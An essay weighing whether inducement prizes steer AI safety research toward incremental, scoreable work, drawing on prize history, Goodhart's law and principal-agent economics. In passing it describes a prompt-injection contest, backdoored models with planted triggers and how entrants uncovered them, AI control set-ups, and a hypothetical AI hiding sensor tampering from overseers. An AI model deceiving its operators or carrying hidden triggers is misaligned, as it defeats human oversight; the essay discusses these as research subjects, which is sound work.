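# Whether inducement prizes favour incremental and demonstrable AI safety results

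## How safety prizes pay, and four ways they could bias research

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever meets a stated goal. Windham, in *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests*, describes two famous ones. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea. In 1919 the New York businessman Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris, and Charles Lindbergh won the prize in 1927. Sponsors now offer similar prizes for research on AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Several of these prizes concern alignment research, which UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) describes as looking for ways to make AI systems do what people intend without causing harm, and to keep people able to oversee and control them.

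A prize sponsor needs some way to tell who has won, but many problems in AI safety have no obvious test. So prizes might draw researchers toward work that can be scored or demonstrated, and away from conceptual problems that take years to yield results. To find out whether they do, it helps to know first what the prizes are and how they pay.

### Prizes, grants and medals

A grant-maker pays before the work is done, based on the plan and the people behind it, and loses the money if the plan fails. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research this way, announced its first 60 grants along with new money that brought its total to £27 million. A prize sponsor pays only for success, so researchers have to finance the attempt and bear the loss if it fails.

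A grant-maker also has to know whom to back, while a prize sponsor needs to know what success looks like but not who will achieve it. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* therefore recommends prizes where nobody can predict the winner and anyone can easily verify a solution. The committee behind the National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007) hypothesised that prizes would attract more individuals, informal teams and companies than grants do, because entrants need not prove beforehand that they can succeed. It also thought prizes might attract fewer academic institutions. Replying to a reader, a co-author of the review *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* conceded that the literature was not clear on when a sponsor should choose a prize over a grant.

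Recognition prizes, such as the Nobel Prizes or the Fields Medal in mathematics, honour past achievement. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) leaves them out and counts a prize only if the sponsor named a well-specified goal and an amount before anyone reached the goal. A physicist may hope for a Nobel, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awards the physics prize, does not publish a list of discoveries that would earn one.

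Entrants need to know the terms of an inducement prize. Challenge Works' *A Guide to Challenge Prizes* (2026), which draws on more than 100 contests the organisation has run, says that clear victory conditions let teams decide rationally whether to compete. Vague conditions can also lead to disputes. Parliament's longitude prize, for example, asked for a "practical and useful" method. The clockmaker John Harrison built a sea clock that passed its trials, but in Windham's account the Board of Longitude never gave him the prize money. Historians attribute this to the astronomers who had come to dominate the Board and favoured a rival method. AI Impacts, however, lists the prize as awarded to Harrison.

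To write the rule, a sponsor has to replace what it wants, which the National Research Council calls the goal, with something a judge can observe, which it calls the objective. In the Council's example, the Ansari X Prize, the organisers apparently wanted a space tourism business. Nobody could yet test for that, so they asked for a craft that carried people to a height of 100 km and back twice within two weeks, with at most 10 per cent of its weight replaced between flights. The Council's committee thought that finding such an objective was the hardest intellectual part of designing a contest.

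### Scored, judged, milestone and retroactive prizes

A scored prize goes to the entry with the best number under fixed rules. In machine learning the number usually comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Organisers tend to show the results on a leaderboard, a running table of who stands where. Entrants who can see the tasks, or who can submit again and again and watch their score move, can tune a system to those particular tasks, much as a student can memorise last year's exam. A careful organiser therefore keeps back a held-out test, a set of cases that entrants could neither see nor tune against. An example of a scored safety prize is the White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026, in which, as the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains, entrants estimate the average output of a small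 neural network and try for the lowest mean squared error within a limit on computation. (The Alignment Research Center is a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. It has nothing to do with the ARC Prize, a contest built on puzzles that test general reasoning.)

In a judged prize, experts read the entries and use their discretion to choose winners. The Alignment Research Center ran one for its Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) problem. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the problem as roughly how to get a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer. Judging takes experts' time, and Delaney warns that entrants may learn to please the judges instead of doing good work. Sponsors can also combine judging with scoring. In the White-Box contest, the center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside money for the method that its researchers think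 most improves their understanding, whatever its score.

A milestone prize pays for a defined step toward a larger goal. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was looking for what it calls heuristic estimators, algorithms that estimate a quantity, such as the variance of a neural network's output, from arguments that fall short of proof. ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions that arose in this work. One question gives $m$ entries of a symmetric $n \times n$ matrix $M$, including the whole diagonal, and asks for a way to tell, in time roughly proportional to $nm$, whether the missing entries can be filled in to make $M$ positive semidefinite. This means that $v^T M v$ is never negative for any vector $v$. The other asked for a fast way to construct such a matrix, given some entries of a product $AA^T$. A solver could win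 with a fast algorithm, or with a proof that none exists based on a hardness assumption already in the literature. Nobody fully solved either problem, but ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* lists three partial awards of $500 each.

A retroactive prize rewards completed work once a sponsor can see what it was worth. It resembles a recognition prize, and it induces new work only if researchers expect similar awards in future. For example, the Corrigibility Research Fund pays prizes for the year's best work on AI systems that keep humans in charge, with no application needed, according to *Announcing the corrigibility research fund* (2026).

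Deadlines could also bias research towards incremental work. Some sponsors reward the best entry at a fixed date, while others wait for the first entry to pass a threshold. Challenge Works associates fixed dates with incremental goals. It contrasts these with its own Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance, which promised £8 million for a test that could tell a bacterial from a viral infection in under an hour. The organisers did not know whether anyone would win, and they kept the prize open for almost a decade before a team did. An inducement prize can therefore set a distant goal, at least when the sponsor can define success precisely.

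### Incremental and demonstrable results

Complaints about prizes often conflate incremental results with demonstrable ones. An incremental result improves a known method within an accepted way of framing the problem. A result is demonstrable if outsiders can quickly check its success by a test, a score or a working example. If a team cut the error rate of a standard detector of dishonest answers from 8 per cent to 7 on a public benchmark, the result would be both incremental and demonstrable. Critics of scored prizes have this sort of result in mind.

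But a short proof can be easy to check and still change what people work on. The Alignment Research Center expected a correct answer to its matrix questions to be about as easy to verify as a paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. While that prize was running, Eric Neyman proved, in a related result, that no fast estimator can have a certain set of properties the Center wanted unless P and PP, two classes of computational problem, are equal, which theorists think very unlikely. The proof did not raise any benchmark score, but it led the Center to give up one of the properties and aim for a weaker one. This is conceptual progress, which includes better problem statements, new approaches, and proofs and counterexamples that change what researchers should try. The Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes also reward deep results that can be checked, though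 AI Impacts counts only one of the seven as awarded.

Other conceptual work has no such check. If someone proposed a new account of what it would mean for an AI system to accept correction, experts might argue for years about whether it was an advance. A modest refinement of that account would be incremental and just as hard to demonstrate. So a prize could strongly favour demonstrable results without favouring incremental ones, if the sponsor can find deep problems with checkable answers. People disagree about how many such problems AI safety contains.

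### The streetlight effect and Goodhart's law

The streetlight effect is researchers' term for searching where looking is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be. It comes from an old joke in which a policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a street lamp. The man says he dropped them in the park, but the light is better here. Searching under the lamp can still be sensible, because the chance of success is the chance that the keys are in a given place multiplied by the chance of finding them if they are, and in a pitch-dark park the chance of finding them may be close to zero. The bias arises when people choose where to search only by how easy it is, without considering how likely the answer is to be there.

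Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its aim once people are rewarded for raising it. It generalises a 1975 observation about monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. For example, a benchmark might count how often a model refuses dangerous requests. A high count may be a fair sign of a careful model while nobody is competing on it, but if there is a prize for the highest count, somebody will enter a model that refuses everything.

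### Four separate claims

People who say that prizes distort safety research may mean any of four things, and one can be true while the others are false.

Topic selection is the claim that sponsors offer prizes only where they can specify success, so some problems never get one. In 2007 the National Research Council committee suggested that sensible winning conditions may be hard to find in many fields, and that prizes may suit basic understanding less well than grants do. Delaney ranks technology for verifying how others use their computing power as the most promising subject for a safety prize, partly because a sponsor could specify it in technical detail. Delaney doubts that anyone could describe a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize, and suggests using panels of experts instead. One could test the claim by asking safety researchers which problems matter most,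 without mentioning prizes, and comparing their list with the problems that have carried prize money. A mismatch would support topic selection but would not show any harm, because grants may pay for what prizes leave out.

Prizes could also affect which approaches entrants choose. Entrants may prefer a safe method that slightly improves their score to an unfamiliar one that could fail outright. Challenge Works argues nearly the opposite, that paying for outcomes frees people to try radical methods. In its contest to purify water from the Moon, the finalists' techniques ranged from distillation to ultrasound. But Challenge Works runs prizes for a living, and we can't tell from the variety among finalists what the same engineers would have tried under a grant. The best evidence would come from experiments that randomly assign similar people to different reward rules and record what they attempt.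 Contest archives are weaker evidence because people who enter contests may differ from other researchers.

Score validity concerns the winning entry, whatever its author's motives. The claim is that the winning score stops tracking the aim, which is Goodhart's law applied to a contest. Some of this happens without any gaming. Suppose an entry's score is the sum of its true merit $A$ and an error $E$, both measured from the average entry, independent and normally distributed. Then the expected merit of an entry with score $s$ is

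$$s \cdot \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

where the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of merit and error. If the two variances are equal, an entry that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points better. The top scorer is still the best bet in this model. That can fail once entrants find ways to raise $E$ on purpose, especially if doing so is cheaper than raising $A$. A held-out test removes the part of the error that comes from tuning to particular cases, but it cannot help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing in the first place. The evidence to look for is how winning entries do on something outside the score: new kinds of cases, different models, a determined attacker, or actual use.

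Delaney worries that a prize may displace more important work by drawing people away from it. The risk depends largely on who enters. Windham reports that when the German industrialist Paul Wolfskehl left money in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, few serious mathematicians attempted it at first, while eager amateurs tried and failed. That prize probably took little time from other mathematics. A safety prize would displace more research if its entrants came from the small group already working on harder problems. To measure displacement, an evaluator would have to trace what entrants worked on before and after the contest, and compare them with similar researchers who did not enter. Such evaluations are rare. A review published by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found very few studies of whether inducement prizes led to more innovation at all.

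## The case that scored prizes pull research away from the hardest problems

Evaluators have rarely checked whether prizes displace better work, so people who fear that scored prizes would harm AI safety argue mainly from the nature of the field's problems and from economic theory. Their oldest argument is that alignment has no measurable result to score. About ten years ago, one advocate of an X Prize for AI safety proposed rewarding an AI that could take over a complicated video game world and would still do good there, as judged by a human panel. A sceptic in the same discussion thought prizes were probably a bad idea because nobody could name a clear, measurable target that would make AI safer.

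Even people who wanted a prize fund for alignment shared part of this worry. The advances they most hoped for would turn an informal idea into a crude first mathematical formalization, and a judge would have to decide whether it captured the idea. Benchmarks are easier to write for areas where researchers have already made technical progress, so a fund that relied on them could support useful work and still neglect the most important work.

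### Goals that a sponsor can specify

In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, considered whether to help set up an alignment contest with tens of millions of dollars or more in prizes. The investigator, who had no experience with prizes and spent about 16 hours on the question, was mildly excited about the idea if someone could run it especially well. The FTX Future Fund, a short-lived charitable fund, supplied some of the candidate problems. One was to reverse engineer every part of a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition system. Another was to make a vision system almost perfectly robust to adversarial examples (images altered to fool it) without lowering its average performance.

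Rethink Priorities observed that successful inducement prizes had often dealt with engineering problems that have a clear "victory state", and guessed that an alignment prize would help experimental research more than theory. It also warned that a prize close to engineering could take research hours away from theory. But to make the judging credible, it recommended moving the challenges closer to engineering, where judges can tell whether something worked, and avoiding an enormous prize for philosophy or theory. It thought outsiders were unlikely to commit resources if winning only meant that five alignment researchers liked their answer. A sponsor who cares about theory may therefore end up funding engineering in order to run a contest that people trust.

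Entrants' preferences could also pull research away from the hardest problems. Rethink Priorities had heard that contests run by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, drew more participants when the topic was close to mainstream research. It took this as a reason to wait until a well-cited paper had formalised a topic before launching a massive prize on it. By then, someone has already done much of the conceptual work without the prize. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is a conversation rather than a count of entries.

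The investigator guessed that people had spent about 3.1 million hours on AI safety since 2000, and that a reasonably successful prize would add another 175,000, or about 88 years of full-time work. The second figure assumes that the prize would be one-fortieth as attractive as the Clay Institute's mathematics prizes, a comparison the investigator later doubted. The added hours are a gain only if they are new, and a colleague, Marie Buhl, pointed out that many entrants would have to come from outside alignment, because otherwise the contest would just redirect alignment researchers towards certain problems.

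Four years later, Delaney also doubts that sponsors can specify solutions even to narrow parts of the alignment problem, and warns those who set bad winning conditions that "people will Goodhart you". Specifications can also go out of date. Delaney thinks some problems in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, suit prizes well. For example, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with. But the field could change direction within a year, as it did when researchers lost interest in sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's activity into separate features. A prize for better sparse autoencoders might have kept people working on them after they had reason to stop.

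Delaney adds that prizes discourage competitors from sharing early results and failed attempts. This could be especially harmful in conceptual research, where a clear account of why an idea failed may be the most useful thing a researcher can offer. Someone competing for the top score has little reason to write that account before the deadline.

### What a benchmark would miss

Some alignment researchers go further and say that the central problem would not show up in a benchmark at all. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) focuses on what he calls the "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI system's abilities start to work far outside the situations it trained on but its alignment does not carry over as well. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but once people became capable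 enough, they invented birth control. Similarly, training might produce a system that does what its developers want until it becomes much more capable.

Soares asks how we would build a very capable AI that predictably turned as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody wants such a machine, but its goal is at least simple. Diamond is carbon atoms in a particular lattice, whereas "tell the operators the truth" depends on what the operators believe and which phrasings would mislead them. Soares thinks we have basically no idea how to keep a system aimed even at making diamond once its abilities start growing rapidly, and that learning to do so would be an enormous advance.

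He contrasts this with a benchmark from Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues, who were working on how an AI should extend its goals to new situations. The benchmark uses images of faces with words written on them. In the labelled images the expression and the word always agree, so a classifier could learn to read either one. In the unlabelled images they can disagree, as when a smiling face has SAD written across it. A good algorithm detects that either feature would explain the labels and prompts a person to say which one they meant.

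Soares thought this was worth doing and that it would be embarrassing not to try, but he didn't see how it would get a far more capable system to pursue a chosen concept in the first place. His colleague Rob Bensinger compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. On this view, if a sponsor had offered a million dollars for the top score on the face images, the winner could have got every image right and told us almost nothing about the sharp left turn.

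A good score on ethical questions would also not show whether alignment is easy, because people on both sides of that dispute predict one. Soares expects today's language models to learn to answer ethical questions about as easily as other questions, and so do people who think alignment will be easy. He also does not expect much more warning before the turn than researchers already have.

Armstrong disagreed. After many years in the area, he and his colleagues had concluded that the key insights would not come from high-level philosophy or mathematics, at least for now. They thought practical experiments were necessary and would lead to theory, and said their own understanding had already improved this way. Soares doesn't refute this. He says he is summarising his views without the full arguments and has probably misunderstood some of the plans he criticises. He also supports a variety of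 research, including interpretability. His complaint, which he sums up as "death by problem not assailed", is that very few people work on the problem he expects to be fatal.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, sees a similar obstacle in Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of getting honest answers from a model. His example in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) is sensor tampering. Suppose an AI runs a factory and can alter what the cameras show. If it hides an accident, the people watching never learn that anything went wrong. They can't train the system to stop, because they don't know which days to penalise, and they can't tell whether an attempted fix has worked.

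A benchmark for detecting tampering needs correct answers to mark against. An organiser could stage some tampering, keep a secret record of what happened, and score each method on how often it uncovers the truth. That would be a reasonable experiment, but it would only cover kinds of tampering the organiser knew how to stage. A contest has no way to include the worrying cases, which are the ones nobody thought of.

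### Why easier problems attract researchers

Wentworth believes that most of the field already works on problems where progress is easy rather than on the hardest ones, and offers two explanations. The first is selection, which he illustrates with two imagined newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for work on technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having them argue in front of a judge. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The field rewards him for these visible results, although nobody can readily tell whether his work makes human survival more likely. If this happens often enough, most of the people left in the field will be doing work like Bob's.

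He also thinks researchers flinch away from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, gets as far as sensor tampering and briefly wonders whether one could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She sees nowhere to start and within seconds turns back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the choice, perhaps by telling herself that the simpler version will make useful progress on the margin, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest.

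This is a plausible account of how people behave, but Wentworth offers little evidence that it describes most of the field. He assumes that most researchers are avoiding the hard problems, and says he won't try to persuade those who disagree. He also allows that the easy problems may be the right ones. Some researchers rejected his examples, saying that nobody had shown debate to be a dead end. Others pointed out that critics once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real understanding, a judgement that now looks wrong.

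Soares and Wentworth aren't writing about prizes in these essays. They describe a field funded mostly by grants and salaries, so scored prizes can't be the main cause of what they saw. But a scored prize could strengthen the selection. Bob would have a score that rises every week and a chance at a large prize, while Alice would earn nothing for discovering that her approach doesn't work. A grant-maker who understood the problem could at least decide to fund her for another year.

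### Paying for one task when two matter

Economists have studied a similar problem in ordinary jobs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure. The opponents argued for a fixed salary instead.

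In a simple version of their model, a worker puts effort $t_1$ into a task the employer can measure and $t_2$ into one the employer can't. For an alignment researcher, $t_1$ might be time spent raising a benchmark score and $t_2$ time spent finding a better statement of the problem. The employer sees only $x = t_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error, and pays $\alpha x + \beta$. The fixed wage is $\beta$, and $\alpha$ is the bonus per unit of measured performance. The effort costs the worker $C(t_1, t_2)$.

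The worker puts more into each task until the cost of a little more effort equals the pay for it:

$$C_1 = \alpha, \qquad C_2 = 0,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of a little more effort on each task. The second condition doesn't mean that the worker ignores the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, and stop when more of it would become a burden.

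Now suppose the employer raises the bonus slightly. Differentiating both conditions gives the change in unmeasured effort:

$$\frac{dt_2}{d\alpha} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2}.$$

$C_{12}$ is how much extra effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. It is positive when the tasks compete for time and attention. The denominator is also positive because, in the model, the marginal cost of effort on a task rises with the effort spent on it. So a bigger bonus for the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one. Each extra hour on the measured task displaces $C_{12}/C_{22}$ hours of work on the other.

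The best bonus from the employer's point of view is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement error. The bottom line shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. The top line subtracts the value of the displaced work. If an hour of benchmark work is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of theory worth $300 an hour, the top line is $100 − $150, which is negative. The employer should then discourage the measured work, even though it is useful in itself.

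Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result for jobs that are worthless if the unmeasured part goes undone. If an hour on either part is equally demanding for the worker, any bonus for the measured part leads the worker to put no effort into the unmeasured part, so the best contract is a flat wage. With a flat wage, people who enjoy a certain amount of work don't mind how they divide it, so they are willing to do what the employer thinks best. A salaried theorist is in roughly this position.

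The result reverses if the two kinds of work help each other. In the model, $C_{12}$ is then negative, and a bonus for measured work also increases unmeasured work. Armstrong's claim that experiments on image classifiers lead to theoretical insights roughly fits this case. How often this happens in alignment is an open question, and the answer may differ between benchmarks.

The harm also depends on the same person doing both kinds of task. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A scored prize that attracted only people from outside alignment would come close to this arrangement, which is another reason Buhl's question about who enters matters.

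A contest also differs from the job in the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to piece rates and commissions, where pay rises steadily with output. A prize for the top score may pay nothing for second place, so an entrant has to think about what rivals will do.

### Races toward easy projects

Competition can make easy projects more attractive. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) model firms that choose which inventions to work on, and find that they race to discover easy but less valuable ones. Ordinary patents and prizes can't correct this because they reward what someone actually invented, without accounting for what firms could have invented instead. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, printed on the blog Marginal Revolution (2017), patents and prizes may even leave society worse off than no policy.

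*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) later applied the idea to the Covid-19 pandemic. In its numerical example, a vaccine is worth 10 if it comes first and a treatment drug is worth 6. Whichever comes second loses half its value, because the first has already dealt with part of the problem. Inventing the vaccine first gives a total of 10 + 3 = 13, and inventing the drug first gives 6 + 5 = 11. With enough firms working on them, both inventions would arrive quickly and society would want the vaccine first. But the drug is easier to invent, so a firm that pursues it has a better chance of inventing something before its rivals do.

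The resulting pull toward the drug is

$$(N-1)(\lambda_B \pi_B - \lambda_A \pi_A),$$

where $N$ is the number of firms, $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the payoffs for inventing the vaccine or the drug first, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the rates at which a firm working on each one succeeds. If the drug is twice as quick, with rates of 2 and 1, the second bracket is 12 − 10 = 2. A firm on its own feels no pull. With two firms the pull is 2, and with eleven it is 20. Raising all the payoffs attracts more firms, so it can make the bias worse. If safety contests work in the same way, a larger purse would bring more entrants and give each of them more reason to choose something quick.

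Using data on projects from January to June 2020, before large government subsidies could have much effect, Bryan and colleagues estimated that 74 per cent more firms would have worked on vaccines if a planner had chosen projects for society's benefit. Most of the gap arose because firms could not capture the full value of a vaccine. Racing between firms accounted for a smaller part, which remained even when the researchers assumed that firms earned the full social value of their inventions. These estimates come from a model of drug companies, and AI safety researchers may respond quite differently.

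Not all economic theory supports this case. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) find that competition draws too many resources into the problems with the highest payoffs, so researchers tackle good problems too soon. In their model, the problems that pay best are also the ones that matter most to society. That no longer holds if a scored prize pays the same for a minor improvement as for a major discovery. The concern that entrants will choose easy work therefore applies more to scored prizes than to funding from a sponsor who can recognise a major discovery and pay more for it.

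### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose a sponsor offers $1,000,000 for the top score on a safety benchmark. An entrant can tune a known method, which has a 10 per cent chance of winning, or try a new approach, which has a 2 per cent chance. A winning tuned method would be worth $200,000 to society, while a winning new approach would be worth $20 million because it changes what other researchers can do.

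| Choice | Chance of winning | Entrant's expected prize | Value to society if it wins | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tune a known method | 10% | $100,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Try a new approach | 2% | $20,000 | $20 million | $400,000 |

An entrant who cares only about the prize will tune the known method, because its expected winnings are five times those of the new approach. But the new approach has twenty times the expected value to society. Doubling the prize would double the expected winnings from both, so the entrant would still choose the known method. To change that choice, the sponsor would have to change what the prize rewards.

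The harm this does depends on what the entrant would have done otherwise. Someone who would have worked on an unrelated job adds $20,000 of expected value by tuning. A theorist who would have pursued the new approach anyway, with the same chance of success, costs society $380,000 by switching. At most ten entrants can each have a 10 per cent chance of winning a single prize. If one of them is a diverted theorist, the other nine could all be newcomers and would still add $180,000 in total, less than half of what the theorist's switch loses.

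The example depends heavily on the new approach being much more valuable. Because it is one-fifth as likely to win, it has to be worth at least five times as much, or $1 million here, before society should prefer it. The critics believe the real gap is far larger, but they have no way to measure it. The example also assumes that both attempts cost the same and that a failed attempt is worth nothing. If a new approach taught researchers something even when it lost, society would have more reason to want it tried, but the entrant's expected prize would stay the same. Entrants who dislike risk would find tuning even more attractive. But if new ideas produced the best scores often enough, entrants would choose them anyway.

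The case also depends on the score being unable to distinguish a minor improvement from a real solution. If Soares and Wentworth are right, the two could get the same score on any test we know how to run today.

Finally, the example assumes that money motivates these researchers. Suppose instead that an entrant values each dollar of benefit to society at 21 cents of their own money. The two choices are then almost equal, and anyone who cares more will try the new approach. Many people enter AI safety because they worry about catastrophe, so many entrants may care this much. Buhl doubted that money would be a big motivation, and thought that the people it did motivate might not be the best researchers. If so, a scored prize would distort the best researchers' work less, but also do less to recruit them.

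Prestige could have the same effect as money. One reader who replied to Delaney thought people overestimate the importance of a big pot of money, and that prestige would be the main reward in something like a Nobel Prize for AI safety. Another answered that money can help create prestige. A young researcher who doesn't care about the million dollars may still want to be known for the top score, and tuning would be the more likely way to get it.

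## The case for making more safety problems scoreable

Advocates of scoring more safety problems agree with the critics that researchers will work hard to raise a public score. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside, its first employee, want safety research to take advantage of this. In the center's *Devising ML Metrics*, they argue that metrics drive machine learning, so anyone who wants to draw researchers to a neglected problem has to define a metric for it. Otherwise, researchers can keep improving the things that already have scores.

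In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) had already listed four candidates they thought were ready for research: making systems withstand hazards, spotting hazards, steering what systems do, and reducing the dangers of deploying them. Benchmarks have since become the most common response to AI risks, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which traces this to computer science's older culture of benchmarking.

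### Turning a worry into a number

Soares and Wentworth doubt that a benchmark can capture the hardest parts of alignment. Hendrycks and Woodside think much of the conceptual work goes into writing the benchmark. In their experience, the hardest step is turning a vague idea into a metric, and most ideas for benchmarks are bad or premature. Once someone has a good idea, collecting the data is mostly grunt work. They suggest asking researchers what they mean by a vague concept, writing down the phrases they use, and checking how many of those phrases a proposed test would cover.

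Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. Anyone designing a benchmark for it has to decide whether it means agreeing with a false belief, praising a bad poem, or abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. A model could do well on one of these and badly on the others. Separating them helps researchers state the problem better, which is one kind of conceptual progress.

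Their advice also shows which problems suit a benchmark. They want enough test cases to detect an improvement of 1 per cent, which usually means at least a few thousand. If a model answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model gets half the questions right, the standard error of its score is 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 1 point with 2,500. This matters to Hendrycks and Woodside because researchers struggle to improve a method step by step if they can't see small gains. They also tell anyone introducing a benchmark to show in the same paper that a modified method already beats a simple one. A benchmark that follows this advice is designed to reward incremental progress, and it has to exclude problems that nobody knows how to start on.

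Hendrycks and Woodside would also keep human judges out of the scoring. They think that if people have to mark the answers, the benchmark's author hasn't formed a clear idea of what good performance is. They accept that entrants can exploit the quirks of any benchmark, and that the underlying problem may remain after a benchmark is solved. They propose writing new benchmarks that expose what the old one missed.

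The Center for AI Safety has paid people to make safety problems scoreable. Schmidt Sciences funded its SafeBench competition, which opened in March 2024 and took entries until February 2025. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 submissions on robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. Eight winners shared $250,000, including three first prizes of $50,000. One first prize went to AgentDojo, which Invariant Labs built with ETH Zurich to test whether AI agents stay useful and secure under attack. Another went to Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark from a team of students and professors, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*.

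SafeBench was itself a judged prize. A panel considered, among other things, how clearly each entry assessed safety, which no leaderboard could have measured. So even the people who most wanted scores needed experts to decide what was worth scoring. We also can't tell how much new work the prize money induced. AgentDojo's developers released it in 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, before winning, and might have built it without the prize.

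### Cheap checking and unknown winners

Once a benchmark exists, a sponsor can often score another entry for the price of some computing, whereas human judging is slower. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose its first Alignment Project grants. Staff assessed more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then read the full proposals. One criterion was the team's capability, which is hard for an unknown applicant to prove.

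A scored contest can reward results regardless of who the entrants are. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan offered $300,000 to people who could get AI agents to obey instructions hidden in content such as web pages, so that developers could learn where their safeguards fail. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on the company's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom few grant-makers would have thought to fund.

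These advantages matter more for some parts of AI safety than for others. Delaney's first choice for a prize is compute verification. A sponsor could ask for a device that limits an existing data centre to running AI models, not training new ones. The sponsor could set cost and quality requirements for a prototype, or promise to buy a certain number of devices. AI control, which means containing an AI system that may be working against its operators, falls somewhere between compute verification and alignment. Entrants might use a weak model to catch the malicious actions of a stronger one, with a minimum success rate and a limit on computing. Delaney thinks AI policy is probably a bad fit. The ranking runs roughly from engineering problems to conceptual ones, as the critics would predict.

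The backdoor puzzle that Jane Street ran with Dwarkesh Patel is an example of a scored interpretability problem. zxsimon writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours training hidden behaviour into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants had to find the input that set off each model's hidden behaviour. They got the complete weights, a way to question the models and look at their internal activity, and a smaller practice model.

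In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, another entrant, tushard, reports the results Jane Street announced afterwards. About 15 people solved the practice model, which output the golden ratio when given the first 15 digits of pi. Three people solved the first large model. Its trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid of cells, and the model responded with the next position. Nobody fully identified the triggers in the other two models.

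The organisers could check any answer because they had planted the triggers, but the entrants often couldn't check their own. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claimed to have solved all three large models, which doesn't fit with Jane Street's later announcement. tushard found that telling the first model the year was 2025 repeatably made it write less secure code, but this wasn't the trigger. An inspector looking for a backdoor that somebody else had planted would find similar oddities and have no organiser to confirm whether any of them was the trigger.

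The puzzle attracted outsiders. One entrant, an astrophysicist by training, spent weeks studying the models' internal activity without success. On the last day he compared the first model's weights with those of the public DeepSeek-V3, which showed him what the organisers had changed and led him to the Game of Life. He said he had stuck to basic methods. Comparing weights was a sensible way to win, but the method requires an unmodified copy of the same model, which a real inspector may not have.

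A sponsor can sometimes block such shortcuts. For an earlier puzzle, Jane Street built a neural network that gave 0 for almost every input, and designed it so that solvers couldn't simply work backwards from the output they wanted but had to think about what the network was doing. Entrants can only solve a problem like this by understanding the network, so the sponsor doesn't need a judge to assess their understanding.

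### Handing scored problems to AI researchers

A newer argument for making problems scoreable is that AI agents can then work on them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out that every hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on vaguer, riskier ideas that need human judgement. If agents took over the well-specified problems, people would have more time for those ideas, so scored problems would help conceptual research instead of displacing it.

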